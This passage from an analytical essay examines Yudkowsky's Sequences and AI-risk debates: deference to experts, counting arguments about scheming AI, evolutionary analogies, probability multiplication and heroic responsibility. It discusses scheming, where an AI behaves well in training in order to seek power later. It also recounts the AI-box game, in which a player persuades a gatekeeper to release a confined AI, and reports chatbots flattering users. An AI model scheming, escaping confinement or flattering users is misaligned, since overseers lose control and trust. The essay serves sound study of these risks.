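- many people would have to change at once, and nobody gains by changing first.

Academic publishing is an example of the third. Researchers might all prefer cheaper journals, but each needs papers in the prestigious ones to get a job.

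Yudkowsky also describes trying this himself. He became convinced from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. The bank changed course under a new governor in 2013, and Yudkowsky writes that real growth reached 2.3% after a period of decline. The actual change was much less striking. Japan's economy had grown by about 4% in 2010, as it recovered from the financial crisis, and by more than 1% in 2012. It grew by about 2% in 2013 and hardly at all in 2014, when a rise in sales tax held back spending. Yudkowsky may still have been right about the policy, but several famous economists had been making the same criticism for years, so he hadn't outsmarted the profession.

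His other personal example is his partner's severe winter depression. An ordinary light box hadn't helped, so he filled their home with more than a hundred bright bulbs, and he reports that it worked. One case is weak evidence, but the idea was reasonable. In 2022 Sandkühler and colleagues published a small randomised trial in which very bright whole-room lighting did about as well as a standard light box. They didn't test whether the brighter lighting helps people for whom a light box has failed.

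### The case for deferring to experts

Specialists usually know which mistakes other people have already made. How far an outsider should trust a disagreement with them also depends on how often the specialists are wrong. Suppose an outsider examines 100 claims that specialists accept, and rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. If five of the claims are false, the outsider rejects four of them and about 9.5 true ones, so only 30% of the objections are right. If 50 are false, the outsider rejects 40 of them and five true ones, so 89% of the objections are right.

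The mammogram problem also applies to finding mistakes in a field. Someone who feels sure of having found one should first ask how common such mistakes are. If they are rare, most apparent finds will be false alarms, like most positive tests for a rare disease, so even a skilled outsider should usually expect to be wrong.

The blogger Topher Hallquist made a related argument in a 2015 attack on LessWrong, which Alexander's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) quotes at length. Hallquist accepted that an ideal reasoner might not need the rules of science, but pointed out that people aren't ideal reasoners. He compared Yudkowsky's argument to opposing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. He also objected to a character in the essays who complains that scientists used to take thirty years to solve a problem. Some problems are hard, and an outsider who wants to solve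 them faster usually has to become an expert first.

Alexander answered that someone who believed clear thinking was easy wouldn't write hundreds of essays on it. Rocket scientists spend years reading textbooks, but there are no equally good textbooks on how to think clearly, and he called the Sequences "a cry for textbooks". He said he wanted "to give experts better tools", not to have readers defy them. His reason was practical, since he was training as a psychiatrist and his two mentors, both among the best in the state, often gave him opposite answers to the same question when he had a patient to treat.

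Alexander's other example was parapsychology. A well-conducted review of experiments on psychic powers had found evidence for them with a *p*-value of about one in ten billion, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such results. That would be enough to accept psychic powers by the usual standards, but flawed experiments could produce the same results, and they are far more common than proven miracles. He thinks that scientists who remain unconvinced are already reasoning as Yudkowsky recommends.

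This is a good defence of using priors, but parapsychology is an easier case than many-worlds. A reader who rejects psychic powers agrees with most scientists, but in *The Dilemma* Yudkowsky asks readers to disagree with most physicists. Alexander said that he knew nothing about quantum mechanics and that he often found Yudkowsky very overconfident.

Yudkowsky relied on an outsider when he wrote that dietary scientists had killed millions of people by ignoring their own evidence. He linked to an article by Gary Taubes, a journalist who blames refined carbohydrates for obesity. Alexander judged that about half of Taubes's claims were wrong, a quarter were right but already well known, and a quarter were right and too little known. He thought this was a decent record for a contrarian, but it is a poor one for readers who can't tell which claims are right. American experts later dropped their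 advice to limit total fat, so Taubes was partly right about the official view, but his own theory of obesity did badly in trials.

Alexander wrote in the comments that he didn't know anyone with a principled way of choosing between always trusting their own arguments and always deferring to the majority. The first leads people to decide that everyone who disagrees is stupid, and the second would require them to believe in God because most people do. *Inadequate Equilibria* gives some guidance on which fields to distrust, but less on how to test one's own judgement once a field looks unreliable.

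### Scholarship and originality

Muehlhauser shared much of Yudkowsky's low opinion of academic philosophy. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), he complained that philosophers rely on their intuitions without asking how the brain produces them. He thought that even those who take science seriously spend too much time reinterpreting dead philosophers and arguing against the existence of God. He told readers with a new problem to start with cognitive science or AI, and considered about 95% of philosophy useless for his purposes.

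But he wanted his friends to write more like academics. He wished Yudkowsky's best ideas weren't scattered over hundreds of blog posts in a private vocabulary, and recommended articles of under 20 pages that used standard terms and cited earlier work. A professional philosopher wrote in the comments that he had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, to five of the world's leading decision theorists. None of those who replied had understood the main idea, and he blamed the paper. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published an article by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein on a later version of the theory.

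In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that the Sequences cite too little of the academic work they resemble. He expected that readers would therefore think LessWrong's views were more eccentric than they are, give Yudkowsky credit for other people's ideas, and have trouble finding further reading. He listed dozens of earlier works to help them.

Yudkowsky thought this went too far the other way. He replied that his essays on evolution and on heuristics and biases did name their sources, and that Muehlhauser had overstated how closely the more philosophical essays matched earlier work. Muehlhauser said he had never denied their originality, and the two seem to have disagreed less than their readers supposed. One reader, a doctor, said the post had made him less likely to read the Sequences, since he could go to the original literature. A defender answered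 that the doctor could find most of the material in a few hundred scholarly books, but would not do so.

The essays' entertaining style is a good reason to read them, but Yudkowsky could have kept it and still cited the sources he left out. The omission matters most to readers who are deciding how far to trust him against the experts. If they think he discovered everything in the essays himself, they will overestimate how often he has been right when academics were wrong.

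### How the attitude has held up

The replication crisis supported Yudkowsky's view that published results deserve less trust than they get under the rules of science. When about half of the papers in a field fail to replicate, an outsider's doubts are often justified. But he didn't apply this skepticism to the psychology he used, and he presented as fact several findings that later failed to replicate. His main example of scientists going wrong came from physics, where the experiments are excellent.

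The replication crisis also did not show that individuals should rely on their own reasoning. In 2005, before Yudkowsky began the essays, the medical researcher John Ioannidis used a Bayesian argument to show that most published findings in some fields were probably false. Psychologists then responded with new rules, such as announcing a study's methods in advance and testing many more people. These psychologists made science stricter, as Yudkowsky wanted, but they did it by trusting individual researchers even less.

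AI risk is a much better example for him. Wiener and a few other eminent scientists had warned of dangerous machines, but in the 2000s most of the sustained work was done at MIRI, which was outside academia, and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which was on the edge of it. Few AI researchers took the subject seriously then. By 2023 many of the best-known ones did, including Hinton. Alexander could point out that Hallquist himself had given money to reduce AI risk when hardly any experts would endorse the cause.

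Noticing the problem early didn't give the outsiders a quick solution. MIRI spent years on mathematical theories of ideal reasoning, then started new research in 2017 that it kept mostly private. In 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. The methods AI companies adopted came from ordinary machine learning. In 2017, for example, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour, trained a second model to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions to reward the AI. Companies later used the same approach to turn language models into helpful assistants.

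Some of the researchers who developed these methods had long taken part in LessWrong's discussions, so the outsiders contributed people and a reason to do the work. Yudkowsky doesn't think such methods will control an AI much more intelligent than people. If he is right, the progress so far may not matter much, but his own institute didn't find an alternative.

### Publishing on forums

People who think academic journals are slow and conventional have less reason to write for them. Much early work on alignment appeared on LessWrong and later on the Alignment Forum, where a researcher could post an unfinished idea and get objections the same day. Posting there suited a small field with few experiments and no journals of its own, but it also meant that academics rarely came across the work and often couldn't follow it when they did.

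Comments served partly as peer review. When asked how he had checked his quantum physics essays, Yudkowsky said he relied mostly on the fact that neither Hanson, nor the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, nor any of several thousand readers had told him the physics was wrong. Their silence is some evidence, since many of those readers knew physics, but an expert who finds a mistake in a long series of blog posts may just stop reading. Criticism in the comments can also be left out when essays are republished. The book, for example, includes Yudkowsky's essays on zombies but not his exchange with Chalmers about them.

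Navaie wants the field to replace these informal habits with rules. He argues that alignment needs stricter standards than most AI research, because a safety researcher has to show that something terrible *won't* happen and can't test this by letting it happen. Many readers take nearly the opposite lesson from *The Dilemma*. But Navaie's argument follows from Yudkowsky's own account of why science needs rules, since people are most likely to fool themselves where experiments can't correct them.

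His proposed code has eight principles. Researchers would have to share their data and methods, report failures as well as successes, and match the strength of their claims to the evidence. They would also have to invite independent teams to attack their results, and keep a running list of what they don't know. The demands depend on how others will use a claim. Someone sharing an early idea, as people often do on forums, would only have to label it as conjecture, list the main uncertainties and declare any conflicts of interest. A company that used a result to justify releasing an AI system would have to meet the whole code.

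Navaie allows exceptions for dangerous information. Researchers could share it only with approved outsiders or delay its release, but a named committee would have to record publicly that it had withheld something and when it would reconsider. He also suggests choosing some important claims by lottery for independent testing, to discourage empty compliance.

Navaie scored eight influential papers against the code, giving each 0, 1 or 2 on every principle. A second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the scores. Navaie writes that independent verification and the recording of uncertainty scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table supports this only for uncertainty. On verification, four papers on learning from human preferences averaged 0.75, and the single papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1. The exact numbers hardly matter with so few papers,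 but outside checks are meant to catch this kind of error.

The code would be expensive to follow, and Navaie expects that a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. He suggests that conferences require it for publication, that regulators write parts of it into their rules, and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on trying to refute important results. He acknowledges that nobody has shown the code to improve research, and proposes a trial in which one group of projects follows it and another carries on as before.

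## How habits of argument from the essays shape AI debates

Much of the debate about AI risk takes place on the same forums as the essays, and people on both sides argue in ways that Yudkowsky taught or named. Five of these habits recur. Nobody can show that a particular person learned one from the Sequences, since forecasters and philosophers use some of them too. But Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at MIRI, Soares and Max Harms, are on one side of most of the disputes below, and their opponents often cite Yudkowsky.

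### Comparing AI with past technologies

Yudkowsky's advice about planning is to ignore the details of a project and ask how long similar ones took. Psychologists call this the outside view. Yudkowsky thought it worked badly for AI, because nothing similar enough had happened before. In a 2010 LessWrong post, "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter", he complained about people who used it to end arguments. If one person picks a group of past cases and says AI will go the same way, that doesn't settle the question for someone who would have picked a different group.

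Bostock (2025), in *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, suggests that comparing something with a group of similar things works when one group is obviously the best to use. Other cars, for example, are a good guide to what a Honda will be like. But a horse is both a herbivore and a mode of transport, and the two groups suggest different things about it. AI also fits two groups. One is technologies such as electricity and aeroplanes, which took decades to spread. The other is new kinds of intelligence, where the only close precedent is the human species, which took over the planet.

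Soares and Carlsmith argued about precedents in 2021, when Soares criticised Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Carlsmith answered him point by point. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares claimed that an AI's power could jump suddenly as its thinking gradually improves. He argued that someone who has done 90% of the reasoning needed to design a molecular machine doesn't have a machine that works 90% as well. Carlsmith replied that there is also a sharp line between flying and not flying, yet the first aeroplanes in 1903 went only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvements before one could cross the Atlantic. He was more impressed by another of Soares's examples, that trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours of work that six-year-olds can't in a million.

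They also chose different precedents for how governments would react to an early AI disaster. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage than the pandemic. The outside view doesn't include a rule for choosing between these precedents.

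One can reasonably reject a comparison by naming a difference that would change the result. Aircraft designers, for example, could crash a prototype and build another, whereas Soares thinks the first serious failure of a very powerful AI could kill everyone. That is a substantive reply to the aeroplane example, and people can argue about whether it is true. Saying only that AI is unprecedented isn't enough, because every invention is unprecedented in some way.

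The outside view can also be useful without a precise group of past cases. Carlsmith had two doubts of this kind about his own report. He felt that it described "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Neither doubt gives a number, but both are reasons to be less confident in any detailed forecast, including one that everything will be fine.

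### Counting possible minds

When someone expects a powerful AI to be kind, a reader of the Sequences may call this anthropomorphic and point out that few possible minds resemble ours. Carlsmith examined a more careful version of this argument in a 2023 report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can seek power later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help it achieve nearly all of them. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well in training, so training will probably produce one unless something prevents it.

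Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Researchers had trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 worked examples out of 100 million possible pairs. A rule that fits those examples can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 problems. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, because there are 19,999 possible sums. By the counting argument, the network should have memorised the examples and learned nothing about addition, but networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems.

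Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad rules, citing networks that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained to be nearly perfect on their training examples but hardly better than guessing on new ones. These networks' internal settings were often close to those of a normal network that got 98.5% of new examples right. So bad networks exist in great numbers, and ordinary training avoids them.

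Belrose and Pope blame the "principle of indifference", the rule that one should consider all outcomes equally likely unless one has a reason to favour some. But people can divide up the outcomes in different ways, and the probabilities depend on which way they choose. A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it with its corners on the circle. The answer depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle.

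Defenders of the counting argument replied that nobody should count all rules equally. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that simple rules deserve more weight because more of a network's possible settings produce them. This weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It may still predict trouble with goals, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that requires helpfulness. Another commenter answered that the predictions then came from the weighting and the counting added little. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads 60% of the time, give or take three points.

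The second commenter also described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than collect the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin. This gives some support to both sides. Training did produce the wrong goal, and a small change corrected it, but only because the researchers knew what had gone wrong.

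The same argument appears in the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It explains that an AI may not pursue what its makers trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". That is a good answer to someone who thinks good performance guarantees good goals, but it doesn't show how likely bad goals are, which depends on what training tends to select. The 2026 post illustrates this with evolution. Most possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, but evolution often produces legs because they are useful.

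Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope are right that the same reasoning would have led people to give substantial weight to memorisation. But it was reasonable to worry about memorisation before anyone had much experience of training large networks. Their parody is much more effective against the claim that scheming is *likely* than against the claim that it deserves investigation.

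Belrose and Pope also accuse the pessimists of anthropomorphism. They think that people who call something inside an AI its "objective" then imagine the AI wanting things as a person does. They describe a hospital program in which a language model suggests plans for an operation and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through far more plans, it would find odd ones that happened to score well, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the managers into cancelling surgery. The example shows that a system can search very hard for a high score without plotting, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies train to carry out long plans themselves.

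Optimists and pessimists have a similar disagreement about existing chatbots. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in a review of the 2025 book that current AI models are "nice and friendly". Harms replied that some had flattered their users or turned hostile, and that the rest look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. The blogger agreed in conversation that it was more accurate to say the models don't act independently than to call them nice. Friendly behaviour in a chat is some evidence that a more powerful system would be friendly, since hostile behaviour would have been evidence against it. But Harms is right that it is poor evidence about how the system would behave when it could gain something by being unfriendly.

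### Arguing from evolution

People quote Yudkowsky's phrase "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" to argue that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another. They also use human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI ability. Human brains improved slowly over millions of years, and then human power grew enormously within a few thousand while the brain hardly changed. Soares calls the equivalent event in AI the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to spread quickly to many new areas, while the methods that kept it safe stop working.

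Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Humans got round this by teaching their children, and Pope attributes the leap to the learning that culture was then able to preserve. He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. On those assumptions, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

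AI developers don't leave such a reserve unused. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of starting millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned. Pope therefore calls evolution "a very bad reference class" for AI. He imagines engineers who worry that their cars will explode because those of an earlier firm, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. But insane clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Other engineers can learn almost nothing from its explosions, and Pope thinks AI developers can learn just as little from evolution.

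In a related argument about goals, Pope disputes the usual story that evolution "trained" people in one environment and they misbehaved in another by using contraception. Each person's brain learns afresh from birth, so a modern person is a new mind that learned from different experiences. Comparing her with her ancestors therefore doesn't show how one trained system changes when its circumstances do.

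Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He objected that hardly any historical comparison would meet Pope's standard, because the exact causes nearly always differ. He also noted that Pope himself often cites similarities between humans and AI when they suggest a good outcome. Pope's essay, for example, recommends looking at how individual people learn instead of how the species evolved.

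Mowshowitz then imagined a different history, in which civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He argued that everyone would take that history as a reason to worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more. This argument uses Yudkowsky's rule of conservation of expected evidence, which is correct as a matter of probability. But it works best for someone who doesn't know why the leap happened. If Pope has fully explained the leap, and its cause is missing from AI, then knowing about the leap should hardly change anyone's forecast.

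The better reply is that the cause may be present after all. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out the training data they needed. Mowshowitz thinks these are much like people working out how to teach one another, which is how Pope explains the human leap. Pope expects a smaller jump because there is no huge reserve to draw on, and he thinks researchers could test the process as it went along. Their disagreement is now mostly about how AI research works rather than about evolution.

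The argument returned with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies heavily on comparisons and parables. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review, complains that the book offers an extended metaphor in place of evidence and has no testable theory. Bentham's Bulldog thought that evolution was fine as an illustration but that the book should have dealt with the differences between evolution and AI training. He thought the most important was that evolution selected for fitness, not for organisms that explicitly cared about fitness. Harms replied that training is much the same, because it rewards what an AI does and not what it believes. Bentham's Bulldog also pointed out that developers want AI to behave well in unfamiliar situations and can choose its training accordingly, whereas evolution wasn't trying to prepare people for contraception.

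Harms agreed that such foresight helps, but doubted that developers would look far enough ahead. He imagined, for example, a digital copy of a person that edits its own mind until it wants to do nothing but accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns such a being, just as nothing in human evolution concerned condoms. The blogger had also asked what in an AI corresponds to people's liking for sex, which evolution encouraged only because it led to children. Harms listed habits of current chatbots, such as telling people what they want to hear and ending answers with a question. These suggest that training can reinforce side effects its designers didn't want for their own sake, but they are far from a desire for power.

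Harms also pointed out that the book's online material makes its case without relying on evolution. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. This avoids Pope's objections, but it repeats the counting argument and leaves open which of these preferences training would produce.

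Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and create minds that want another, but it is poor evidence of how often this will happen when intelligent designers are watching for it. Carlsmith made much the same point to Soares in 2021, although he considered the overall risk serious.

### Multiplying the steps

The essays on the conjunction fallacy teach readers that every extra condition makes a story less probable. Carlsmith applied this to AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021), which splits the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true. The table also includes Soares's "off the cuff" figures for the same premises.

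| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build very capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that seem attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 90% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% |
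| This grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%, and Soares's is about 69%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and in May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post announcing the report, objected that 5% meant being 95% sure no such disaster would happen, which seemed to the commenter far too confident.

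The objection from Yudkowsky's side predates the report. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes a general mistake in which someone cuts an event into stages and says, "But you should avoid the Conjunction Fallacy!" One example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

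Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes. They don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. In a world where Trump has won four stages, he is evidently a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the fifth should be easier. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding more stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

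Soares applied the third point to Carlsmith's report. If a cautious person says roughly 50% at every step, multiplying six steps gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the method had produced it. Soares's own answers showed a smaller effect. He got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six-step version, and he thought even 77% was too low.

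Soares also objected that Carlsmith had divided only the catastrophe into steps. Someone could equally say that humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and do it well. Multiplying cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these steps gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but they illustrate the problem, since a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival add up to 27.5% when they should add up to 100%.

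Carlsmith had already discussed several of these problems in the report. He included a version with fewer premises, and accepted that his total was a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen in other ways. But he thought some claims do have many parts. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who refused to split that into steps would overestimate its probability. He added that some of his premises seemed largely unrelated. For example, the difficulty of alignment doesn't obviously depend on how soon powerful AI arrives.

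Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate by counting its steps without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example", but readers couldn't see which of the three errors Kaufman had made. One participant in a forecasting tournament said the best forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time.

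Multiplication can also exaggerate a danger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many separate routes to an event inflates its probability if the estimate for each is slightly too high. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total should be 18%. This matters for Soares's 2022 argument that AI could cause ruin in many ways, any one of which would be enough.

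Bentham's Bulldog knew about the alleged fallacy and multiplied anyway. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods succeed if it doesn't, 60% that people notice the danger and shut the systems down, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity even so. The chance that all five protections fail is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

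He considered even this risk appallingly high. Harms's most useful criticism was that the second and third protections overlap. Several of the blogger's reasons for trusting better methods, such as steering the AI with rewards and training it in varied environments, were also reasons for trusting ordinary training. The third step assumes that ordinary training has failed, which is a reason to expect similar methods to do worse. If better methods had a 40% chance of success in that case, the total risk would double to 5.2%. If people also had only a 30% chance of stopping the AI in time, it would be about 9%.

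Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps happened, and if the list doesn't leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Soares's suggestion of building a case for survival in the same way is a good check that anyone can do. Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't help without saying which number is wrong.

### Running out of alternatives

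In Yudkowsky's story about the burning building, one wording of the wish after another fails. He has other reasons for thinking no short wish is safe, but much of the story's persuasive force comes from these failures. Bostock considers this kind of argument the worst common mistake among rationalists and effective altruists. In what he calls "exhaustive free association", someone thinks of several possibilities, rules out each one, can't think of any more, and treats the question as closed.

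His example from AI is a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who considered how an AI might kill everyone. As he tells it, they thought of pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none would kill every last person, and gave a very low probability of extinction. They didn't consider that an AI running a huge industrial economy might overheat the atmosphere as a side effect. A tournament participant disputed this in the comments, writing that most of the superforecasters never made such a list, because they couldn't imagine AI becoming different enough from normal technology to attempt any of it. In this account, the forecasters still drew a conclusion from what they couldn't imagine, but it was about what AI could become rather than how it could kill everyone.

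Belrose and Pope do something similar at the end of their essay. After rejecting the main published arguments for scheming, they conclude that its probability is "perhaps 0.1% or less". They briefly give some reasons why training might work against scheming, but most of the essay attacks other people's arguments. Refuting those arguments removes a reason for concern but doesn't show that scheming is that unlikely.

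Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for a solution to alignment and kept "coming up empty-handed". A failed search is evidence that no solution exists, but how much evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an existing one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable solution exists. If the researchers would have found it 80% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, their failure lowers it to about 44%. The 20% figure seems closer, because MIRI's researchers were few and worked mostly on mathematical approaches, and until recently there were no very capable systems to experiment on. Harms himself says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making a mistake.

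Listing possibilities works well in familiar situations. Bostock's example is planning a party, since people who have been to many parties can list nearly everything they need. Listing also works in mathematics when someone proves there are exactly 523 cases and checks them all. It works less well against an opponent. One reader of *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* blamed adversarial situations for most of the failures, and a hostile AI smarter than people would presumably look for whatever they had left off the list.

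Another reader suggested listing what humans need to stay alive, such as farmland, clean water and a breathable atmosphere at a bearable temperature, and asking of each whether an AI could take it away. This would be safer than listing known disasters, which are only those that people have already thought of or survived. For farmland, the reader answered that companies already buy land and build data centres on it, so an AI with enough money might outbid everyone else.

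## Heroic responsibility and the call to do the impossible

Someone who accepts the argument about AI risk still has to decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky tells readers to set out to solve the problem rather than just do their best, and not to assume that somebody else is handling it. He makes this case in the last book of *Rationality* and, more memorably, in HPMOR.

### Trying and succeeding

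In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes a desperate effort from an extraordinary one. A desperate effort means doing the usual things with all one's strength, which may let someone lift more than usual, but not a truck. An extraordinary effort means doing something unfamiliar that other people may not expect or understand. He complains that people called work on Friendly AI futile because profit-seeking companies or armies would build the first powerful systems, apparently without considering that anyone might try to change that.

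Yudkowsky also thinks extraordinary efforts are more dangerous than simply straining harder. Someone who strains too hard may tear a muscle, but a creative plan that goes wrong could "blow up the truck and any number of innocent bystanders". He recalls telling his brother's friend to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason, and that doing so would cause the friend enough trouble for a lifetime.

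*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) argues that people should set out to succeed at "impossible" tasks, by which Yudkowsky mostly means tasks that nobody can yet see how to do. People who only set out to do their best can stop once they have done enough to excuse themselves. Those who set out to succeed should still keep in mind every reason why they will probably fail, because anyone who forgets those reasons will settle for a solution that doesn't work.

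Yudkowsky illustrates this with a game about whether people could safely keep a powerful AI locked inside a computer. He played the AI and tried to talk the other player into letting him out. The other player would get $10 for refusing in the first game and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky won both games and kept the conversations secret. When people offered stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two. He then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The losses "wrecked" him for two days, and he advises readers to save this kind of effort for "very special occasions".

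Yudkowsky's three wins in five games show that some confident people can change their minds. But he admits that the game never seemed impossible to him, so we can learn little from it about problems that do seem impossible. Of those problems, he cared most about Friendly AI, and MIRI's main attempts to solve it failed.

Heroic responsibility comes from chapter 75 of HPMOR. Hermione thinks the responsible way to deal with school bullies is to tell Professor McGonagall. Harry answers that Hermione's job isn't finished until the other girls are safe, and that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept following the rules, leaving it to the person in charge or trying one's best as excuses. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, which quotes the speech, lists the essay on doing the impossible as related reading.

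John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a more ordinary example in *Heroic Responsibility* (2025). A dealership sells a car with a faulty part, and its departments pass the complaint around because handling it isn't anyone's job. The owner has to sort it out, since he will lose money if nobody does. If he hires an outside agency and it fails to run his advertisements, he has to deal with that too, whoever is to blame.

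Commenters objected that an owner is already responsible for his business. They thought a better example would be a junior employee who notices the complaint being passed around and gets the departments to agree on who will deal with it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked whether this meant people must solve every problem that nobody else will. Others answered that people choose which problems to take on, but are then responsible for the awkward parts too. This limit is sensible, but Harry's speech doesn't include it.

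### Rules that good ends don't override

Read on its own, an instruction to get the job done no matter what could justify almost any crime. Yudkowsky argued against reading it that way in several essays in October 2008, within two weeks of his essay on doing the impossible. The best known are "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" and "Ethical Injunctions". He thinks people run on "corrupted hardware", because ancestors who seized power tended to leave more descendants, and they were more convincing if they sincerely believed they were doing it for the tribe. So when someone concludes that a theft or a murder would serve the greater good, this inherited bias is more likely to have misled them than they are to have found a real exception to the rule against it.

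The reasoning is the same as in the mammogram problem. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to break a serious moral rule, and breaking it would be for the best in ten cases. All ten realise this, but 5% of the other 990 wrongly conclude the same about their own case. That makes about 50 people who are wrong and ten who are right, so someone who is convinced has only a one-in-six chance of being right.

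Philosophers sometimes describe a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky accepts that killing might be right for an AI without human biases, but says that a human being can't have the certainty the example requires. He therefore recommends that people keep some prohibitions even when they can't see what is wrong with an argument for breaking them.

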